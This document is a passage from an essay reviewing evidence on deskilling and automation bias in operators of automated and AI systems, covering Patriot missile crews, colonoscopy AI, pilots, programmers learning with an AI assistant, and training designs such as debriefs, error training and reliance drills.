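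Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, interpreted the Japanese data less favourably. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8 per cent of patients without the tool and 0.7 per cent with it, and Henry and East suggested that the tool distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group answered that there were only 47 cancers in all, most of them large enough to be obvious, so the two sets of patients had probably differed. If Henry and East are right, the number of adenomas a doctor finds may be a poor measure of the skill that matters most.

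*Augmentation or erosion?* treated findings from a single before-and-after study as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect. That seems right for the Polish result, and the Norwegian and Japanese results weaken the signal further.

### Learning with an assistant that knows the answer

The evidence is better for people who never acquired the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

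The programmers with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, and they did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill they would need to supervise an AI that writes code for them. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without the assistant learned this skill by making mistakes, since they typically ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, while those with the assistant typically ran into one.

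How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the group into six patterns of use.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
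| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The two people with the best scores let the assistant write the code, as the fastest group did, but then asked it questions until they understood the result. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may already have been keener or more able.

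Some programmers typed out the assistant's code by hand, but they learned no more than those who pasted it. Going through the motions of a task does not necessarily teach it, as critics of rote drills would have predicted. However, the comparison involves only about nine people in each group, and typing something out once lacks the repetition of a drill.

Research on other tasks gives mixed results. *Brainrot* describes a trial in which almost 1,000 management consultants did better at data-science tasks when they had AI. According to Shen and Tamkin, the consultants' new abilities disappeared when they lost access to the AI, which the trial's researchers compared to an exoskeleton. This shows that the consultants learned little from the AI, but it doesn't show that they lost any skill they already had.

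*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had an assistant that would give them the answers, which the experimenters then removed without warning. People who had used it did worse on the next three problems and gave up more readily. Fifteen problems is too short a time to forget fractions, so these people had probably stopped making an effort or had missed the practice the others had just had.

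Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on a test they took without it, and were still somewhat ahead a week later. The benefit lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions a 2024 experiment in which AI help led to neither a later loss of skill nor a lasting gain.

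One comparison in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) is weaker evidence of skill loss than it appears, because participants decided for themselves whether to ask for AI help with logic puzzles. Those who had asked later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but the weaker solvers may have asked more often.

These experiments suggest that an aid slows learners when it does the part of the task they need to practise. The Norwegian trainees loosely fit this pattern, because their tool pointed to possible growths but left them to steer the camera, inspect the bowel and decide what they were looking at. But all the trainees used the tool, and they gained about a year and a half of experience during the study. Without a similar group that never had the tool, nobody can say whether they would have improved faster on their own.

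### Can drills and disuse work together?

Deskilling does not explain the Patriot shootdowns well. The operators who shot down the Tornado were newly trained and had not had years to lose their judgement. If disuse played a part, it did so by slowing their learning. A crew that watches a computer classify tracks for four months gets little practice at classifying them, so the time on the job that should have made up for a short course may have taught them less than it seemed to.

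Drills may protect experienced people against skill loss through disuse. The 747 pilots kept the hand skills they had once practised until they were automatic, and Casner and colleagues warned that future pilots might not keep them if airlines cut back on that initial practice. But drills protect only the skills that people have practised, and keeping those skills could mislead them. A pilot who still flies smoothly by hand, or a crew that can still launch a missile in seconds, may not notice that their ability to diagnose faults has faded.

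Drilled operators may also lose their judgement faster than others if they have less understanding from which to rebuild a forgotten diagnosis. The experiment by Burkolter and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Six weeks after training, the drilled students' misdiagnosis rate on practised faults was 12 percentage points higher than at first, compared with a rise of only one or two points in the groups trained in other ways. The drilled students' performance on novel faults had not changed.

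Drilled students therefore lost some of the skill they had gained once they stopped practising, but they became no worse at diagnosing unfamiliar faults. Six weeks is a short time, however, and the test at two weeks gave everyone some extra practice. The students also had no automated aid diagnosing faults for them between tests. An operator who watches a machine do the task every day may forget more slowly than someone who stops doing it, or may pick up worse habits.

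No known study has compared people trained in different ways before and after they worked with an automated aid. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a similar study. An employer would introduce a checking tool to its teams in random order, so that some teams had used it for longer than others, and researchers would test everyone without it. They would also give randomly chosen teams extra training to replace the lost practice. To answer the critics, they would also need to vary the type of training, giving some teams drills and others varied problems.

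### How well the fourth premise holds up

The critics' fourth premise is that deferring to the machine removes the practice that would build an operator's judgement. This is well supported for beginners who let the machine do the whole task. In Shen and Tamkin's randomised experiment, the people who relied most heavily on the assistant generally learned least. But the premise does not hold for everyone who uses a machine's answer, since some people learned a good deal by questioning it.

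For experienced operators, the premise is plausible but much less certain. Pilots do seem to lose thinking skills after a computer has done that thinking for them for years. The evidence from colonoscopy is contradictory, and the decline in Poland, if the tool caused it, came too soon to be mainly due to lost practice.

The critics' feedback loop also requires people whose judgement has weakened to then defer even more. None of these studies measured whether people who had lost a skill, or had not learned it, were quicker to accept a wrong answer afterwards. The programmers took a quiz, the pilots flew without their computers and the doctors examined patients with the tool off.

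The programmers had not been drilled in Trio, but they still learned less when the assistant did the work. The more disuse can explain an operator's poor judgement, the less reason there is to blame his initial training.

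## Training designs meant to build judgement

Several training designs give people practice in noticing that something is wrong, explaining it and choosing what to do. Some are supported by good evidence, but nearly all of it is about how well people perform rather than how much they rely on a machine.

### Scenarios and debriefs

Hawley and colleagues describe scenario-based training as a cycle. Trainers analyse the job, list the skills it requires and turn them into learning objectives. They then write a scenario with events that make the trainee use each skill. If a missile crew has to learn to question the computer, the scenario must include a track that the computer has misidentified.

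For each event, trainers need a performance measure, which lets an observer say whether the crew took a particular action, and a standard for judging whether they did it well enough. For the wrongly identified track, the measure might be whether the crew looked for a second source of information, and the standard that they did so before authorising a launch. Afterwards, the instructor works out why the crew fell short, discusses it with them and lets them try that part again.

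Job analysis is often the weak point. The Defense Science Board complained in 2003 that the Army rarely did it properly, and called this the "original sin" of Army training. Trainers are tempted to update an old task list even when automation has eliminated the job it describes.

Debriefs have the best evidence. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples totalling 2,136 people and found that debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had debriefs would do better than about three quarters of those who did not. The effect was about the same in simulators as in real work.

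Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a discussion as a debrief only if participants worked things out for themselves, the purpose was learning and not assessment, the discussion concerned specific events, and the information came from more than one source. By this definition, an instructor who simply tells a crew what they did wrong is not holding a debrief, and a commander who uses the discussion to decide whether to certify them isn't either. Crews whose certification depends on the discussion also have a reason to hide their doubts.

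Debriefs are quick and fairly cheap. Good scenarios cost more because trainees soon learn to recognise them, so trainers have to keep writing new ones. Scenarios also need instructors who are expert at both the job and teaching.

### Preparing for surprises

Hawley and colleagues wanted trainers to treat the Patriot accidents of 2003 as examples of a broader class, so that trainees would not simply memorise each surprise. The Tornado, for example, was a friendly aircraft that could not identify itself and flew like a weapon. An instructor could follow that case with a damaged jet that has lost its radio and is diving for the nearest runway, then a drone transmitting an out-of-date code, and ask the crew what the three have in common. The exercises should also include real missiles, or the crew will learn that odd-looking tracks are always friendly.

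The researchers Marvin Cohen, Raja Parasuraman and Jared Freeman suggested teaching operators to trust a machine in some situations and not in others. To teach this, an instructor has to know where the machine is unreliable and why. Hawley and colleagues therefore wanted developers to test systems to their limits and be "brutally honest" about the results. They were not sure that even well-prepared operators could adjust their trust in this way, and asked for more research.

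The Dutch flight experiment, in which nine of ten pilots with variable practice landed safely, is the best evidence for unpredictable training. But such training is hard to keep unpredictable. NASA's *Training for Emergencies* collects anonymous comments from people at an aviation symposium. One said that each class of new pilots at an airline handed the next a book listing the examiners and what each of them asked in the simulator. Another urged airlines to "train for situations, not procedures".

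Trainers can also prepare people for the first seconds of a surprise, whatever its cause. *Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) describes a study of 40 two-pilot airline crews by Mike Gillen, a Boeing 737 captain. Some crews had a briefing and an hour of simulator practice in a set of callouts. They were to bring the nose to the horizon, set the power to 80 per cent, level the wings and only then analyse what was wrong.

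Half the crews faced iced-up airspeed probes at high altitude, and the other half had a landing-gear warning when short of fuel. Assessors scored them from 1 to 5, with 3 as the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Crews with the training averaged about 3.7 in both scenarios, and those without it averaged 2.67 and 2.60.

The callouts are themselves a rote drill. Pilots can use them to stabilise the aircraft without knowing what has failed, which gives them time to use their judgement. However, the trained crews had also just spent an extra hour in the simulator, which may account for some of the difference. Gillen did not test whether the benefit lasted.

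### Learning from errors

In error training, the instructor explains the basics of a system, then sets difficult tasks without giving step-by-step solutions. Trainees inevitably make mistakes, and the instructor encourages them with slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" Trainees learn from their mistakes where their mental models are wrong, and they get used to staying calm and checking their own reasoning when something fails.

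Keith and Frese's *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* combined 24 studies with a total of 2,183 participants. Error management training beat the alternatives by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, which would put the average trainee ahead of about two thirds of the comparison group. The advantage was 0.80 for tasks that needed a new solution but only 0.20 for tasks like those in training. There was no significant advantage in performance during the training itself.

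This is roughly what critics of drills would predict, but the effect depends on how much guidance trainees get and where it comes from. Error training had its largest advantage over courses that led people through every step. The advantage was only 0.19 over courses that let people explore freely without encouraging them to make errors.

Trainees who work without an instructor's corrections also need to be able to see their mistakes from the task. Error training had a clear benefit in studies where they could (an effect size of 0.56) and no statistically significant benefit in studies where they could not, although the difference between the two groups of studies could be due to chance. In one study, people learning to search an electronic database did about 0.75 standard deviations worse with error training than with guided training. A poor search still produces a list of results, so a beginner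 may not realise that it was poor.

An air-defence operator who accepts a wrong identification in an exercise may also see nothing on the screen that reveals the mistake, so an instructor has to point it out. In 21 of the 24 studies, people learned to use software or search databases. Kluge's apprentices, who worked on a simulated life-support system, did not handle novel faults significantly better after error training.

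*Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation* (Aliaga, Bavolek and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of a task closer to an operator's work. The researchers randomly assigned 212 trainee emergency doctors in the United States to three versions of a one-hour online course on reading head scans. One group examined each scan and answered hard questions about it before reading an explanation. The second did the same with easy questions, and the third had the explanation from the start. The table shows average scores on a test taken immediately afterwards.

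| Version of the course | Novel cases | Familiar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions first | 60.6% | 75.1% |
| Easy questions first | 45.2% | 73.6% |
| Explanation first | 40.9% | 74.4% |

Aliaga and colleagues report that the doctors given hard questions got about half of them wrong during the course, compared with 16 per cent for those given easy questions. The researchers concluded that the errors themselves produced most of the benefit. But the hard questions also required more detail, such as the type of bleeding and its location, so the group may have learned more from practising a more demanding task. Only 64 per cent of this group finished the test, against 80 per cent of those who had the explanation first. If the weaker doctors gave up, their absence explains part of the difference in test scores.

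All three groups read the same explanations, so this was error training with a lot of guidance. The trial shows that doctors can learn to handle unfamiliar scans better without doing worse on familiar ones. Because nobody in it learned by drill, it doesn't show that doctors would have done badly after drilling.

Trainees may also learn from other people's errors. Keith and Frese describe an experiment in which firefighters studied stories of real incidents. Those whose stories included a commander's mistakes later identified more problems in new scenarios than those who had read only success stories. Such stories cost much less than a simulator, and an instructor can use mistakes too dangerous to let trainees make.

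### What the Navy developed after the Vincennes

The US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, trace it to two incidents, the Vincennes shootdown and an attack on the frigate USS Stark. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Stark's crew made the opposite error to the Vincennes crew by never firing in their ship's defence, so teaching crews to hold their fire could not solve the Navy's problem.

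*Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes one method. An officer builds a story that explains all the evidence about a contact, including what the contact must have done earlier and what it should do next if the story is true. He looks for evidence that does not fit and for assumptions he has made to explain it away. The instructor may then tell him the story is wrong and ask for another that fits the same evidence. A crew that did this with the Tornado's track would have had to consider a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

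*Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, by Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, tested a version of such training on Army officers. It found that the training neither reduced their confidence in their assessments nor made them oversensitive to new information, either of which might have made them hesitate. But building and testing a story takes time, and the Tornado crew had only about a minute. Crews would have to practise until they could do it quickly, or do much of it before an engagement by discussing which friendly aircraft might look hostile that night.

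The Navy's researchers also concluded that ships had to train whole teams. Airlines had already developed crew resource management, which teaches crews to share information, divide work and speak up about mistakes. Hawley and colleagues recommended similar training for air defence crews, on top of sound individual training. Team training of this kind needs crews that stay together long enough to learn each other's habits, which is hard to arrange in an army that moves people often.

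### Airline training, manual practice and apprenticeship

Airlines have traditionally tested pilots on much the same list of manoeuvres at every simulator check. In 2013 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, published a manual for an alternative called evidence-based training. Airlines using it draw on data from accidents, ordinary flights and earlier training to decide which situations their pilots most need to practise. Instructors assess general competencies, such as problem solving and workload management, in realistic scenarios. The programme combines this judgement training with separate drills in basic manoeuvres.

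The "evidence" in evidence-based training refers to the data airlines use to choose the content, not to trials showing that pilots trained this way handle novel faults better. The approach does address the weakness Casner found in the 747 pilots he studied, who handled emergencies well only in their usual form. Airlines must also spend a good deal on data analysis and on training instructors to grade competencies consistently.

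Practice without the automation addresses disuse more directly. Hawley and colleagues pointed out that operators of manual systems can progress from simple tasks to complex ones, whereas a beginner on an automated system may have nothing to do until it fails. They asked whether people need to learn on a less automated system first, but left the question open. The experiment in which programmers learned more without an AI assistant suggests that people often do need to.

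Organisations may not know how much of this practice their people need. AINonline's *FAA's Oversight of Pilot Automation Training Questioned* (2016) reports that, according to government auditors, the Federal Aviation Administration had no process for assessing whether airline pilots monitored automation adequately or kept up their manual flying. What operators practise also matters. Casner's pilots had kept their hand skills but had trouble navigating and diagnosing instrument failures, so more hand-flying alone would not have fixed the problem. For a Patriot crew, the equivalent practice is to identify tracks with the computer's answer hidden, then compare their answer with the computer's.

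A longer apprenticeship gives people more of every kind of practice. At the academy for American air traffic controllers, each trainee had about two instructors in the hands-on exercises, one to coach and one to check particular skills. Controllers who moved to another centre had to restart their on-the-job training. The Federal Aviation Administration had noticed that trainees who spent time observing at a centre before their formal course progressed faster and dropped out less often, though this may be because keener trainees were more likely to observe.

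Staffing is the main difficulty with apprenticeship. An apprentice fills a post for years before he can work alone, and training him takes up the time of a coach who could be doing the job. Hawley and colleagues suggested copying the Army's career path for helicopter pilots, many of whom are warrant officers who fly for their whole careers while other officers move into command.

### What Patriot crews thought they needed

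More than a decade after the Army board's criticism, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators, for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019). The soldiers ranked eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average rank, 6.9, and automation bias had the second lowest, 3.0.

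Most of the soldiers interviewed thought the Army's warnings about automation bias had solved the problem, at least in decisions to fire. Experienced specialists were less sure, and said that operators had to understand the system instead of just memorising procedures. Soldiers had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system on deployment, when they had time and access to the equipment. Drzymala and colleagues concluded that an operator may accept a wrong output because he doesn't know enough to recognise the error. This agrees with the critics' argument, but it rests on interviews, and the researchers did not compare operators who had trained differently.

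They proposed seven changes:

- Develop standard measures of supervisory skills, to use alongside results such as whether the crew destroyed the missile.
- Teach operators why the system does something as well as how to work it.
- Help them form a mental model of the whole chain of command early in training.
- Have them practise predicting the indirect effects of their actions, in team exercises away from the console.
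- Teach crew resource management before crews begin practising air battles.
- Show crews where the information they need comes from and how to share it.
- Train operators in each other's roles before they deploy.

Drzymala and colleagues did not test any of these designs. Several would take little effort to try, and the first would make it easier to test the others. A crew can destroy the right target by luck, so an evaluator who records only the result may pass people who never questioned the track.

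### Dividing the time between drills and judgement

Drills work better for some tasks and varied scenarios for others, so a trainer can sort the tasks before dividing up the training hours. The most important factors are how much time the operator has to act, how clear the cue is, and how much harm a wrong action would do.

Drills suit tasks where time is short, the cue is clear and a wrong action would be fairly harmless, such as responding to an engine fire on an airliner. If the cue is clear but there is plenty of time, operators can follow a written procedure and need less repetition. If the cue is unclear, they need to practise with varied scenarios, especially when a wrong action could be fatal. They should still drill any steps that are always the same, such as how to query a track, so that they can concentrate on the answer.

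The table applies this to five tasks of an imaginary Patriot crew with 40 simulator hours, including debriefs. The crew has already learned in the classroom how the system works, and the figures are illustrative.

| Task | Time available | Cue | Harm from a wrong action | Hours of drill | Hours of varied scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engage a confirmed ballistic missile | Seconds | Clear | High, but delay is also dangerous | 6 | 2 |
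| Identify a track that gives no friendly reply | About a minute | Ambiguous | Very high | 2 | 12 |
| Bring launchers from standby to ready | Minutes | Clear order | High if the system is in automatic mode | 3 | 3 |
| Restore a lost link to headquarters | Minutes | Clear | Low | 2 | 1 |
| Find the cause of suspected false tracks | Minutes or longer | Ambiguous | High | 1 | 8 |
| Total | | | | 14 | 26 |

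Identifying the silent track takes the most training time because its cue is unclear and either kind of misidentification can kill people. For the launcher task, half the hours go on scenarios in which the crew has to notice the system's mode and predict what it will do. Drilling the fixed sequence that the crew carries out when it receives an order is not enough, because in 2003 a correct response to such an order led to the F/A-18 shootdown.

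Once the crew knows the sequences, the trainer should start mixing the drills into scenarios rather than running all 14 hours of drill first. A drill should be the right response in some scenarios and the wrong one in others, so that the crew learns when each drill applies. The trainer would also have to repeat the drills later.

Sorting the tasks reveals one kind that training cannot make safe, however the hours are divided. In these tasks the operator has only seconds to act, the cue is ambiguous and a wrong action would be disastrous. He cannot reason his way to an answer in that time, and a drill may make him take the wrong action faster. Commanders therefore have to decide in advance what he should do when in doubt, and engineers have to give him more time or a clearer cue.

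### Testing whether the training worked

Trainees may improve during training even if their trainer has chosen the wrong method. Keith and Frese cite a 1979 experiment in which people learned three movements, either one at a time or in random order. Those who practised one movement at a time did better during training, but those who practised in random order did better in the test afterwards. A fair comparison of training methods therefore has to test trainees after training, preferably weeks later, because some differences between methods fade within days.

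A test of this training should include faults that the trainees have not practised and do not expect, because trainees who know that a fault is coming will check more carefully than they would at work. Assessors should compare the trainees with people who spent the same time on other training, and should not know who took which course.

For operators who supervise a machine, the test needs separate scores for accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. Suppose that before training a group accepts 50 per cent of wrong advice and rejects 10 per cent of right advice. One course cuts the first figure to 25 per cent but raises the second to 35 per cent. Another course also cuts the first figure to 25 per cent but leaves the second at 10 per cent. The two courses would look equally good on a test that counted only how often operators accepted wrong advice. If the machine is right 95 times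 in 100, however, the first course would raise the group's errors from 12 per 100 decisions to about 35, while the second would reduce them to about 11.

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose that employers secretly plant mistakes in an AI system's advice to test whether the people using it at work notice. Unlike in a rote drill, the user does not know when the test will come or what the mistake will be. Companies already test their staff in a similar way by sending them fake scam emails.

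The employer first decides what kind of mistake to plant. It must be one that the user could have avoided by working alone, since otherwise accepting it would not show that he relied too much on the machine. The employer then assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for any harm and helps those who failed, starting with a simple warning. In Hunter and colleagues' example, an AI system drafts doctors' emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a planted medical error. The software stops the doctor from sending that draft.

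At that rate, a doctor who sent 20 emails a day would encounter only four or five planted errors a year. That is enough to estimate how often doctors across a large hospital miss errors, but not to judge one doctor. Planting more errors would improve the measurement but make the AI system seem less reliable than it is.

Planted errors face stronger objections. One that goes unnoticed could hurt someone, so Hunter and colleagues would run drills for military command staff, including those who control nuclear weapons, only in training environments. Staff may resent being tricked, become anxious, start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer cannot monitor. Hunter and colleagues suggest debriefing everyone afterwards and letting doctors suspend drills in an emergency.

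Even with debriefing, operators who know about the drills could take a real fault for a test and respond with less urgency. Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes the system actually makes, in which case operators will learn to spot the wrong ones. Employers could reduce this second risk by planting real errors taken from the system's records.

Hunter and colleagues outlined but did not run a trial with about 150 medical students. One group would answer questions alone, another would have AI advice, and the third would have the same advice plus one or two planted errors with feedback. In the Berlin experiments, students who had experienced an aid's failures checked it more carefully, which gives some reason to expect a benefit from the planted errors. The experiments also suggest that the benefit could be limited to the kind of failure people have seen.

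### What the rules require

Laws and military directives commonly require training for people who oversee automated systems, but they seldom say how to provide it.

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that provide or use AI to make sure, as far as they can, that their staff have a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on their output. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these articles prescribes a training method or a test, and the Act does not cover military systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed weakening Article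 4 and delaying the rules for high-risk systems, so the duties now in force may differ from the 2024 text.

US Defense Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The version issued in January 2023 also calls for adequate training that helps operators understand what a system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. An army could try to meet the training requirement with drills, scenarios or lectures. The directive sets no minimum hours and does not require a test with novel faults.

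Aviation rules are more specific. The Federal Aviation Administration requires American airline pilots to practise certain tasks in a simulator, including recovering from a full stall and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. An airline could meet this requirement and still teach the tasks in a predictable form. European rules let airlines replace the traditional repeated checks with evidence-based training if their regulator approves. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation surveyed aviation authorities and found that requirements on the use of automation differ between countries.

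The United States is also planning the Enhanced Qualification Program, a new course for some pilots entering airlines. In April 2026 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, asked the Federal Aviation Administration to set a date for issuing the course's requirements. The course should cover automation, standard procedures and crew resource management, according to AVweb's *GAO Urges FAA To Set Timeline on Pilot Training Initiatives*.

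### Redesigning the job instead

Better training may be the wrong remedy if people are unsuited to the job. Hawley and colleagues wanted much better training, but they also wrote that humans make very poor monitors. They thought human limitations made it "nearly impossible" for operators to step in reliably whenever the machine is wrong, as designers expect them to. On this view, better training only slightly improves performance in a role that should not have been created.

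The Patriot accidents partly support this. Tighter criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile might have kept the system from classifying the Tornado as one, whoever was on duty. Such a change helps every crew at once and does not rely on their memory, whereas the Army has to train each new crew. The Navy also worked on its displays after the Vincennes incident. In *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues describe a prototype with displays meant to help officers recognise familiar situations and reason about unclear ones.

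Sometimes the best redesign is to remove the automated aid. Hawley and colleagues cite research by Christopher Wickens and others suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 75 per cent of the time is worse than none.

Engineers can only correct faults they know about, and their corrections can create new ones, as MCAS and the standby arrangement for Patriot launchers did. Unless the machine can safely be left to fail, someone must be trained to deal with whatever the engineers did not foresee.

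Redesign should usually come first for a known fault. Training is a stopgap until engineers make the change, which can take years in military procurement. In the meantime, crews should at least learn that the fault exists. Training has a more lasting use for faults that nobody has predicted.

Redesigning the console can also provide some of the training. In quiet periods, a Patriot console could withhold the computer's identification of a few harmless tracks until the operator had entered his own. It would then show him both and, once someone had confirmed it, the right answer. He would get regular practice with feedback during shifts he now spends watching the screen, and the Army would have a running record of how well he judges tracks without help.
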